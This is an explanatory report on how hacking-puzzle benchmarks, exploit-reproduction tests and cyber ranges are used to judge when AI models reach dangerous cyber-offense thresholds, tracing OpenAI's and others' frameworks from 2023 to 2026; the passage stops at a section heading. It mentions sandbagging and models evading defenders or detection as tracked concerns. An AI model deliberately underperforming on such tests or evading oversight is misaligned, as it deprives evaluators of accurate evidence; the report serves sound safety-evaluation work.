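# How Capture-the-Flag Tests Shaped Definitions of AI Cyber Offense Hazard

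## What capture-the-flag tests measure and what a cyber threshold does

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle. The player gets deliberately flawed software inside a sandbox (a computing environment meant to have no route to real systems) and solves the puzzle by retrieving a secret string of text, called the flag, from that software. Security professionals and students have long used CTFs for competition and training. In recent years, AI companies and government institutes have also used them to test language models, because a model that can find and repair software flaws can often exploit them too, and developers want to know when that ability has become a hazard.

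Two other kinds of test usually accompany the puzzles. In known-vulnerability reproduction, a model must exploit a published flaw. In a cyber range, it must chain several steps across a simulated network to reach a goal. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a written description of what a model can do that, once met, obliges the developer to add safeguards. Thresholds concern real attacks, which are much larger in scope than the tests, so it matters how far the definition of the hazard has shifted towards what the tests can measure.

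### Inside a puzzle

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four competitions into one benchmark for comparing models. Every task has a description of the goal, some starter files and an evaluator. In one task, the target is a website whose login requires a one-time password as well as an ordinary one. The starter files give away the username and password, and the code that checks the one-time password has a bug. The player is an agent, meaning a language model connected to software that runs its commands and returns the output. The agent studies a copy of the site that holds only a dummy flag, then must break into a second copy, on a separate server, that holds the real one. It scores 1 if it submits the real flag and 0 otherwise.

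Most CTF challenges fall into a few categories. Web challenges involve flaws in websites and online services. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. In binary exploitation, the player gives a running program inputs that let the player take control of it, and in cryptography, the player gets around faulty encryption. Zhang and colleagues also include forensics and a miscellaneous category.

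Grading is automatic because the flag comes out only when the attack works. A short program compares two strings, so no expert has to judge the attempt, and developers can rerun the whole set on every new model. Most of the work is in building the tests. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a blog survey of the field, reports that the makers of one benchmark needed 5 to 24 hours of work to recreate each flaw.

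Competitions also supply a measure of difficulty for nothing, namely the time the first human team took to solve each puzzle. In Cybench this runs from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. None of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2024 solved, without hints, a puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. That ceiling is history. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its own CTFs by human skill level, from high school to professional, and had stopped using them by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), because the model's predecessors had already come close to exhausting them. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.)

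Zhang and colleagues concede that a CTF typically shows a single skill in a self-contained setting, while real attacks can string many flaws together, but they maintain that well-chosen CTFs are effective proxies for real hacking. The 2024 results don't show whether that is true, because they include no real attacks to compare the scores with.

### Published flaws and simulated networks

Known-vulnerability reproduction uses flaws found in real software instead of invented ones, but much of it otherwise works like a CTF. The survey describes several designs. CVE-Bench uses 40 critical flaws in web applications and counts any of eight outcomes as success, including logging in as an administrator and altering the database. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the agent must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. ExploitGym gives the agent an input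 that triggers a flaw, and the agent must use it to take control of the machine and get the flag stored there.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, but benchmark designers use the term differently. In a "zero-day setting", they withhold the description of the flaw from the model, and in a "one-day setting", they provide it. The flaw in a zero-day setting has still been published, and a description of it may have been in the model's training data.

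A cyber range comes closer to an attack on an organisation. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI lists 11 range scenarios in which the model must plan a route to an abstract objective and exploit several weaknesses in turn. The model passed eight. MHBench, another range that the survey covers, consists of 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, ten of them modelled on real incidents such as the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. A range score reflects both a model and its tools, and on MHBench the software around the model made more difference than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 of the 40 networks with the best existing agent software and in 37 with software that MHBench's designers had built for the purpose.

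Ranges differ in whether they include an active opponent. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, distinguish ordinary puzzle CTFs and ranges from attack-and-defence CTFs, in which each team protects its own flawed services while attacking those of its opponents. Models that scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge succeeded in 20 to 40% of these contests. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which has its own framework for security agents, and the models are now a generation or more old. The gap between security knowledge and performance against opponents is still a reason to ask which kind of test produced a reported score.

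### Scoring by repeated attempts

A model does not behave identically each time it tries a task, so evaluators run it several times. They often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts fails twelve attempts in a row with probability 0.9^12, or about 28%, so it has about a 72% chance of solving the task at least once.

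| Chance of success per attempt | Best of 3 | Best of 12 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 81% |
| 25% | 58% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Towards the bottom of the table, the measure is less useful for comparing models. With twelve attempts, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time scores nearly the same as one that almost never fails. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, its average is again 10%, but extra attempts add nothing. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o went from 12.5% on a single attempt to 17.5% on the best of three, while the formula would give about 33% if the model had a 12.5% chance on every task.

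Whether best-of-twelve is a fair way to score a model depends on the attack. An attacker with a copy of the software can fail in private as often as the budget allows, and needs only one working exploit. Inside a guarded network, each failure may alert the defenders, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time per attempt gets through twelve steps without a failure only 28% of the time. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI ran each CTF 16 times and reported pass@12, and it counted a range scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. For CVE-Bench, it reported pass@1, explaining that consistency affects cost and whether a model could evade systems that look for mass attempts.

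### The stages of an intrusion

The best-known description of a whole attack is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Its top level consists of tactics, which are the goals an attacker has at different points in an attack. Version 20 has 15 tactics in its part on company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Older writing includes a tactic named Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April.

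A hypothetical attack shows how MITRE's tactics fit together. A criminal gang wants a ferry-engine maker's unreleased drawings because a competitor will pay for them. The gang gathers information on several companies and chooses this one (Reconnaissance), then sets up the accounts and servers it will work from (Resource Development). It gets into the company's network (Initial Access), runs its own code there (Execution), and makes sure it can get back in the following week (Persistence).

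The first machine holds nothing of value, so the gang obtains higher permissions (Privilege Escalation), steals account names and passwords (Credential Access), learns the network's layout (Discovery) and moves on to other machines (Lateral Movement). Throughout, it has to pass for normal activity (Stealth), weaken the tools defenders might use to notice it (Defense Impairment) and stay in touch with the machines it controls (Command and Control). After some weeks it gathers the drawings (Collection) and copies them out (Exfiltration). If it had wanted to stop the factory instead, the final tactic would have been Impact.

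Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and run several at once. A typical CTF covers only a few of these stages. The organizers choose the target, no defender is watching, and the exercise ends when the player finds the flag.

### What a threshold triggers and how a developer decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.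 Hardened roughly means patched, well configured and protected, but companies have no agreed standard for it.

Both levels are based on a threat model, an account of who would attack whom, by what steps, and what harm would result. OpenAI is concerned here with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For a model at High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it must have safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release, and under the 2025 text it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. For its internal use, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, monitored all runs in which it used tools and paused work that did not meet the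 new rules. The wording of the framework may change, since OpenAI was revising it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Other companies have similar thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, identifies two that recur. One covers models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. The report also explains why firms prefer to base thresholds on capabilities. The computing power used in training is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, while the probability of harm is more relevant but very hard to estimate. Capabilities are a compromise, though the Forum acknowledges that picking tests that track cyber risk remains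 difficult.

Each of these thresholds describes what a model could do in the world, not a test score, so somebody has to connect it to test results. One way is to set an indicator score, a result at which the developer no longer rules out that the threshold is met. The inference is deliberately stronger for low scores than for high ones. A model that fails simple puzzles after a serious effort to get the best out of it is very unlikely to be able to run an attack on a defended company, while a model that solves them all may or may not be able to.

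OpenAI used past incidents that did severe harm to identify three skills that its High cyber capability threshold requires: finding advanced exploits, automating a goal-directed attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery. It associated these skills with CTFs, the cyber range and CVE-Bench, but said that excelling on all three benchmarks was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A committee of OpenAI staff and the company's leadership reviewed GPT-5.2-Codex's results and decided that the model fell short on consistency.

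OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that evaluations and expert assessments together meant OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met it. Its CTFs and CVE-Bench had by then become too easy to inform the decision, so OpenAI relied on harder exploitation tests and on long experiments in which its experts ran Astra against a real browser and a real operating system.

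### Construct validity and the streetlight effect

Construct validity is a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what its users think it measures. An arithmetic exam written in dense prose partly measures reading, and one that leaves out division does not measure all of arithmetic. Cyber tests can have both problems.

The better-known problem with CTFs is what they leave out. OpenAI acknowledges that they test scripted attack paths and isolated skills, but not the ability to run a campaign, maintain cover and adapt to an opponent. Its cyber range had no defenders who might interrupt the model, and was tidier than a network that people have worked in for years. Measures of consistency have a subtler problem. A high pass@1 on CVE-Bench shows that a model rarely needs a second try, which may mean that it would make less noise. But CVE-Bench doesn't score stealth, so a model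 could succeed on its first attempt and still set off alarms.

Scores can also reflect memory rather than the skill being tested. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects that the figure is inflated. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different published flaw and took control through that one. This success doesn't show that Astra can work out an attack on an unfamiliar flaw. It is still some evidence of danger, because many real systems run old software with published flaws. OpenAI responded by building a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge ends.

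The streetlight effect is named after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Applied to cyber hazard, it means defining the hazard by what is easy to test. Better tests of the same things won't fix this, because the problem is in the definition itself, whereas poor construct validity means that a test measures a sound definition badly.

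The Preparedness Framework may let the availability of tests influence which dangers OpenAI treats most seriously. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The rule is reasonable because a threshold that nobody can check can't constrain anyone, but it also means that a danger without a test gets weaker treatment. OpenAI does not fully track long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction. It lists this ability as a research category because, it says, its threat model for the risk is not yet mature enough. An immature threat model is not quite the same as a missing test, but the two are connected, since the framework describes some research categories as needing more threat modelling before anyone can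 measure them rigorously. The cyber thresholds do mention end-to-end attacks, but a model can also cross each threshold by discovering and exploiting flaws, whether or not anyone has tested it on the rest of an operation.

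## How hacking-puzzle scores became evidence of hazard, 2023 to 2026

Two definitions of dangerous AI hacking ability published in 2023 differ on how much of an attack a model must handle to count as dangerous.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offered the broader definition. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, listed nine capabilities that could make a model dangerous. Under "cyber-offense" they included finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions after getting into a network, and evading detection by people and software while pursuing a specific objective. They treated deception and long-term planning as separate capabilities. They expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, some of which a human user could supply.

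The US government's definition was narrower. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performed, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security. One of its three examples was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That example does not mention staying hidden or anything else an attacker does once the exploit has worked. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so an official could have read the definition more widely. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

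The order predates the company scores described below, so those scores can't have shaped its narrower wording, even though CTFs test exactly those two skills.

The tests used soon afterwards were narrower than this definition. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and in 2024 one of them, Mary Phuong, led a team there that evaluated the company's Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. The team measured cyber offense largely with sets of CTFs. A CTF normally gives no credit for evading defenders and little for decisions after the break-in, so the team mostly measured the first half of the 2023 list.

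### OpenAI's first levels and first scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, had four levels of cyber risk, from Low to Critical. A model reached Medium if it made attackers much more productive on the key tasks of an operation, for example by saving them more than half their time. OpenAI's examples of these tasks included moving through a network towards a goal, picking out valuable information, remaining undetected and reacting to defenders. Low did not mention finding flaws because, OpenAI argued, the harm at that stage came from using an exploit against a target rather than from identifying the flaw. By contrast, the executive order issued less than two months earlier had built its cyber example on vulnerability discovery.

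CTFs played only a small part in the framework. OpenAI included a mock scorecard to illustrate how it might report results. In one hypothetical entry, people in a hacking contest used a version of ChatGPT that could run commands. The difference between their scores with and without it would measure uplift, the improvement a model gives an attacker over what other tools already allow. The framework did not grade CTFs by difficulty. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

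OpenAI had changed its test by the time it assessed GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model worked alone on 172 CTF tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began sensibly but then stuck with a strategy that wasn't working, or missed the insight needed to solve the puzzle. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk Low, judging that it did not advance real-world exploitation of flaws enough to reach Medium.

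The definition of Medium was about how much faster a human attacker would work, but the test had no human attacker in it. The definition also covered a range of tasks, while the stated reason for the rating covers only exploitation. In principle, a model could fail nearly every puzzle and still halve the time a professional spends sorting stolen documents. The rating was probably right anyway, since a model that can't change its approach after a failure would be a poor helper on most of the listed tasks. But the CTF scores, which were the evidence OpenAI published, don't establish that.

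The next models did better, though progress was uneven. OpenAI allowed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds of tool use.

| Model | Attempts per puzzle | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

The finished o1 scored below its preview version on all three tiers, and at the collegiate level it solved about half as many puzzles. A CTF score is best read as a floor on ability, because it measures only what the model managed with the tools and effort the testers gave it in that test. A lower score for a closely related model is therefore weak evidence that the ability has gone away.

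The tiers are also less informative about models than their names suggest. An expert at OpenAI assigned them by judging what level of knowledge and skill a person would need. For models, the collegiate and professional puzzles were about equally hard. Neither GPT-4o nor o1 did better on the collegiate tier than on the professional one. A "professional" puzzle also does not reproduce a professional attacker's job. It is a puzzle with a flag, though according to rules that OpenAI later published, the solution must chain two or more exploitation steps and must not be something a player could copy from a textbook.

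### The lower tiers disappear

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its cyber levels with the High and Critical thresholds it uses now. It first applied them to two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review committee, placed both below High. OpenAI added its cyber range at the same time. In July it rebuilt its set of CTFs, adding newer puzzles and removing those that were trivial or didn't test anything useful. Percentages from 2024 and late 2025 therefore come from different sets of puzzles and don't form a single trend.

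OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school puzzles in August 2025, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), because they were too easy to indicate much about risk. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting collegiate ones as well. Professional puzzles were becoming easier for models too. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTFs in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI linked the recent gains to models' ability to work for longer without help. It also said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High.

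These two scores only loosely indicate how reliable the models were. Suppose OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, as it did for later models in the series. If every puzzle were equally hard, 27% would correspond to a success rate of about 3% per attempt, and 76% to about 11%. If instead each puzzle were either always solved or never solved, the rates per attempt would be 27% and 76%. The published percentages aren't enough to determine where the actual rates fell between these extremes.

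Outside testers, meanwhile, got much more dramatic results from the same GPT-5. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in live competitions against the world's best teams on behalf of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human entrants and between teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It solved puzzles of medium to senior-level difficulty in 20 to 40 minutes.

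The two results are compatible because 27% is the share of puzzles solved, while 25th place is a rank among entrants, many of whom probably solve very little. But the choice of measure greatly affects how alarming the model sounds, and OpenAI did not treat GPT-5 as High. Reworr and colleagues conclude that frontier AI is "similarly good at hacking" as it is at olympiad mathematics, but their experiment showed only that GPT-5 is good at hacking competitions. Whether that skill carries over to hacking outside competitions is disputed.

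### Training a model on puzzles to find the worst case

In 2025 OpenAI also had to decide whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Testing only the released version wouldn't have shown how dangerous retraining could make it, so for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model but couldn't build one of this quality from scratch.

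For the cyber half of the study, the team trained the model on 264 CTF puzzles from the high-school, collegiate and ungraded sets, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The team kept the professional puzzles for the final test. The model had a web browser and a terminal with security tools, but the team blocked websites that carried solutions.

After the training, the score on professional CTFs rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed at or below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. All the models scored zero on five cyber-range scenarios unless they got hints. The browser also made little difference. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising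 approach, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how far an attacker could get just by trying again. They adapted the usual formula for repeated attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added term, α, accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, attempts are independent. From their fitted curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. If α were 0.5, an arbitrary value, those attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The team thought 367 attempts feasible for a well-funded group privately searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay undetected on a live system.

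The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues took the low scores as strong evidence that the model was below the High threshold, though they would not have taken high scores as proof that it had reached it. They expected a human professional to solve all the range scenarios and most of the CTFs, but did not test this.

The study tested only part of the worst case. In its threat model, advanced attackers automate their real-world tradecraft, the working practices by which they stay hidden and keep access. The training set consisted of puzzles, and the team acknowledges that it contained no real zero-days. The study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much an adversary could raise gpt-oss's CTF score, but it is weaker evidence about training for other parts of an attack. The kinds of failure offer some reassurance, since a model that can't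 manage its time would be bad at those parts too. The simple agent software, which Wallace and colleagues list as a limitation, is a more serious gap. On MHBench, the agent software mattered more than the choice of model.

### The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) contained the most carefully argued use of CTF scores. OpenAI treated this coding model as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High.

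OpenAI started from the three skills it had found in every severe incident it analysed and stated what was wrong with the test for each.

| Skill required in past severe incidents | Test | Limits that OpenAI stated |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits of practical use | Professional CTFs | Attack paths scripted in advance and isolated skills; no phishing, false personas, cover or adapting to an opponent |
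| Consistency, to scale up damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench | Web applications only, where flaws matter less to operations than flaws in the core of an operating system |
| Automating a goal-directed attack from end to end | Cyber range | No defenders or monitoring that might disrupt the attack; fewer distractions than on a real network |

OpenAI was especially blunt about CTFs, writing that they miss "the capabilities that turn point exploits into scalable, resilient cyber operations". This was an unusual criticism for a company to make of a test it was about to use in a safety decision, and it explains why OpenAI called excelling on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

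OpenAI reasoned that a High model has all three skills, and that a model with a skill should pass the matching test, because each test is easier than the real thing. A model that fails any of the tests therefore isn't High, and OpenAI had cleared earlier models on this basis. A model that passes all three may or may not be High, since the tests leave so much out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer use the tests to rule High out. Its practice is to apply the safeguards when it can't rule the threshold out, even if the tests haven't shown that the model is dangerous.

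A false alarm would also have done fairly little harm here. Logged-in users kept the model's cyber abilities by default, under monitoring. Those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity, and OpenAI could route some risky requests to a weaker model. A false all-clear might have given attackers a tool that OpenAI associates with severe harm. Given that difference, precaution made sense even though the model had solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. In March, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model, as described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

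The argument for clearing earlier models has a weak spot. A model is High by definition if it can automate either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, but OpenAI's rule requires it to pass all three tests. A model that is superb at exploitation but hopeless at running operations would fail the cyber range, so OpenAI would conclude that it isn't High even though it meets the definition.

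OpenAI would presumably cite the incident analysis, in which severe harm by either route took all three skills. But that doesn't mean the model has to supply all three. A criminal group with good operators but no talent for exploits could use a model for the exploits alone. Shevlane and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that users can supply some of the capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group also looked at evidence beyond the three tests, which may catch such a case, but the published logic does not.

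GPT-5.2-Codex, the last model that OpenAI cleared, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that it didn't, also scored close together on some tests. OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked the required consistency, which OpenAI tested with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, well within what chance could produce. The two models had the same CTF scores. Only the cyber range separated them clearly, with GPT-5.3-Codex passing 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passing 53%. If the threshold for consistency was between 87% and 90%, chance could have decided which side of it either model fell on.

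### What a score decides in other frameworks

Other developers use puzzle scores in different ways, from supporting evidence to part of the threshold itself. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives them the largest role. It sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning, and a model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In principle, the lines come from scenarios that combine a deployment environment, a threat source and a capability that enables harm. But the yellow line for cyber offense includes safety scores of 0.6 on Cybench and 0.5 on a second benchmark, PACEbench. Safety scores fall as models become better at attacking. None of the 18 models the laboratory tested, all available by July 2025, crossed the line.

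The laboratory concedes that real cyber risk is broader than its benchmarks. But because its threshold includes a benchmark score, the laboratory has to change the threshold whenever it replaces the benchmark, for example because the benchmark has become too easy or its solutions have leaked into training data. If the score appeared only in a test report, testers could replace the benchmark and keep the same definition.

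More commonly, developers define the hazard by its effects in the world but use puzzle scores to decide whether a model poses it. OpenAI's 2024 ratings worked this way, as do those in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes two dangers, a severe attack on critical infrastructure and a broader shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. It rates a model "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in that balance and doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. The test is a set of 50 CTFs from Irregular, which the report calls a meaningful proxy for offensive uplift because the puzzles are hard and the model must solve them unaided from start to finish. This is a reasonable argument that the puzzles are demanding, but it doesn't connect them to the balance between attackers and defenders, which depends on what defenders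 do with the same model.

Meta's Code World Model, which is built for programming, is a borderline case. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes using knowledge tests and CTFs to find out whether the model had the "enabling capabilities" for two disaster scenarios in Meta's framework. This wording presents the scores as an indicator of hazard. The report also acknowledges that the model was not tested on a realistic corporate network, with its identity systems, monitoring and responding defenders, which affect whether an attack is feasible at all. But it still bases its "moderate" cyber risk rating on the test scores, because the model performed no better than other open models.

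Comparing a model with other open models can also mislead, because each release can look harmless next to the last while the field as a whole approaches a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend weighing a model's absolute ability alongside its margin over what attackers can already download.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case of the remaining arrangement, in which the score is only an indicator. A low score can be enough to clear a model and a high one triggers precautions, but neither defines the hazard. This arrangement takes more work than the other two because someone has to state what each test omits, and it depends more on the judgment of a committee inside the company.

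### Evidence narrowed more than definitions did

On this record, the evidence used to assess cyber hazard narrowed, but its definitions mostly did not shift towards what the tests measure. The exception is Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line, where a benchmark score became part of the threshold.

OpenAI's wording is the best place to look for drift, because it runs from 2023 to 2026. In the 2023 framework, a model was High if it could develop high-value exploits against hardened targets without help, or carry out whole operations when given a detailed strategy. The 2025 version keeps both criteria in different words. It drops the Medium level, which contained the only mention in the cyber levels of remaining undetected and reacting to defenders. OpenAI's puzzles couldn't score those tasks, but that is unlikely to be why the level was removed, because OpenAI dropped Low and Medium for every kind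 of risk, including biological weapons.

OpenAI's description of the threat has, if anything, become broader. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it describes the dangerous cases as sustained campaigns that use persistence, custom infrastructure and methods that adapt over time. It concludes that the risk is best assessed "in terms of operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". But in the same card it measures exploitation by counting solved puzzles. The gap between the threat and the evidence was widest in 2024, when puzzles were the only evidence. The cyber range and CVE-Bench partly closed it.

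Newer tests come a little closer to real hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a suite that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and no intended solution. The model gets an objective and has to work out how to achieve it. Irregular still chooses the products and picks objectives whose success it can verify.

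## The case for defining the hazard by what can be tested

For FrontierCyber, Irregular sets objectives whose success it can verify, and the people who write safety rules have reason to define hazards in ways that can be tested too. A company can keep a promise about dangerous capabilities only if it can tell when a model has them. Without a testable definition, the company may break its promise without noticing, and outsiders can't show that it did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework made this its central thesis in 2023, arguing that avoiding catastrophe takes "proactive, science-based determinations" of when and how development can safely go ahead.

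### OpenAI's five criteria

In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI pays closest attention to capabilities it calls Tracked Categories. It measures them for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

| Criterion | What it requires |
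|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI |
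| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could undo it |

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The second criterion requires only that OpenAI be able to make a test, not that it already have one. But the test must closely track the harm, so being easy to score is not enough. A defender of the rule can therefore answer the charge of a streetlight effect by arguing that the rule already requires construct validity and that any fault lies in the choice of tests. That fault may be real, since OpenAI has said that CTFs don't capture what turns exploits into operations.

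OpenAI briefly defends its approach in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mostly on grounds of priorities and speed. It says the criteria identify the capabilities the company should prepare for in advance. Because advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, it wants automated tests that can keep up. Experts then carry out slower "deep dives" to make sure the automated tests measure the right things.

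Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria can become Research Categories. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for them, working on ways to measure them, and publishing summaries where feasible. It sets no High or Critical threshold for them, so no result in these areas automatically requires it to add safeguards. It does list possible responses, such as using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if the model seems to be sandbagging.

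It is unclear whether these criteria will last. On August 18, 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was milder. The company said it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it, but did not mention the five criteria.

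Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds to classify Astra. No new framework appears among the posts dated October 7 to November 9 in its online newsroom, *Safety*. The company has put more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that it was working on a framework to codify them. A safety case can draw on evidence that has no score, so the rewrite could make the measurable criterion less important even if its wording stays the same.

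### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum compares four ways to draw a line.

| Kind of threshold | What it limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | Simplest to measure | More computing power doesn't always mean more risk |
| Capability | What the model can do | Tracks risk better than compute and is easier to measure than risk | Hard to pick the tests that correlate best with cyber risk |
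| Outcome | How far the model helps bring about a specified attack | Connects the model directly to a real harm | Hard to write and test complete, realistic scenarios |
| Risk | How likely or how severe the harm would be | Measures risk itself | Estimates are complex and uncertain |

The case for testability is a case for the most checkable threshold that still tracks the harm, which is why most developers have settled on capabilities. Compute is easier to check but tracks the harm less closely. The Forum also suggests using compute as a first filter, then comparing the new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. The EU's AI Act has a similar filter, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

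Capability and outcome thresholds also vary considerably in how testable they are. Google DeepMind's first cyber level depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can observe in a laboratory. Meta's first level describes a fully patched corporate network, which a tester could build. The Forum concedes that developers must judge when uplift is "significant", and that this makes it hard to compare companies' findings.

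### Why law favours a testable line

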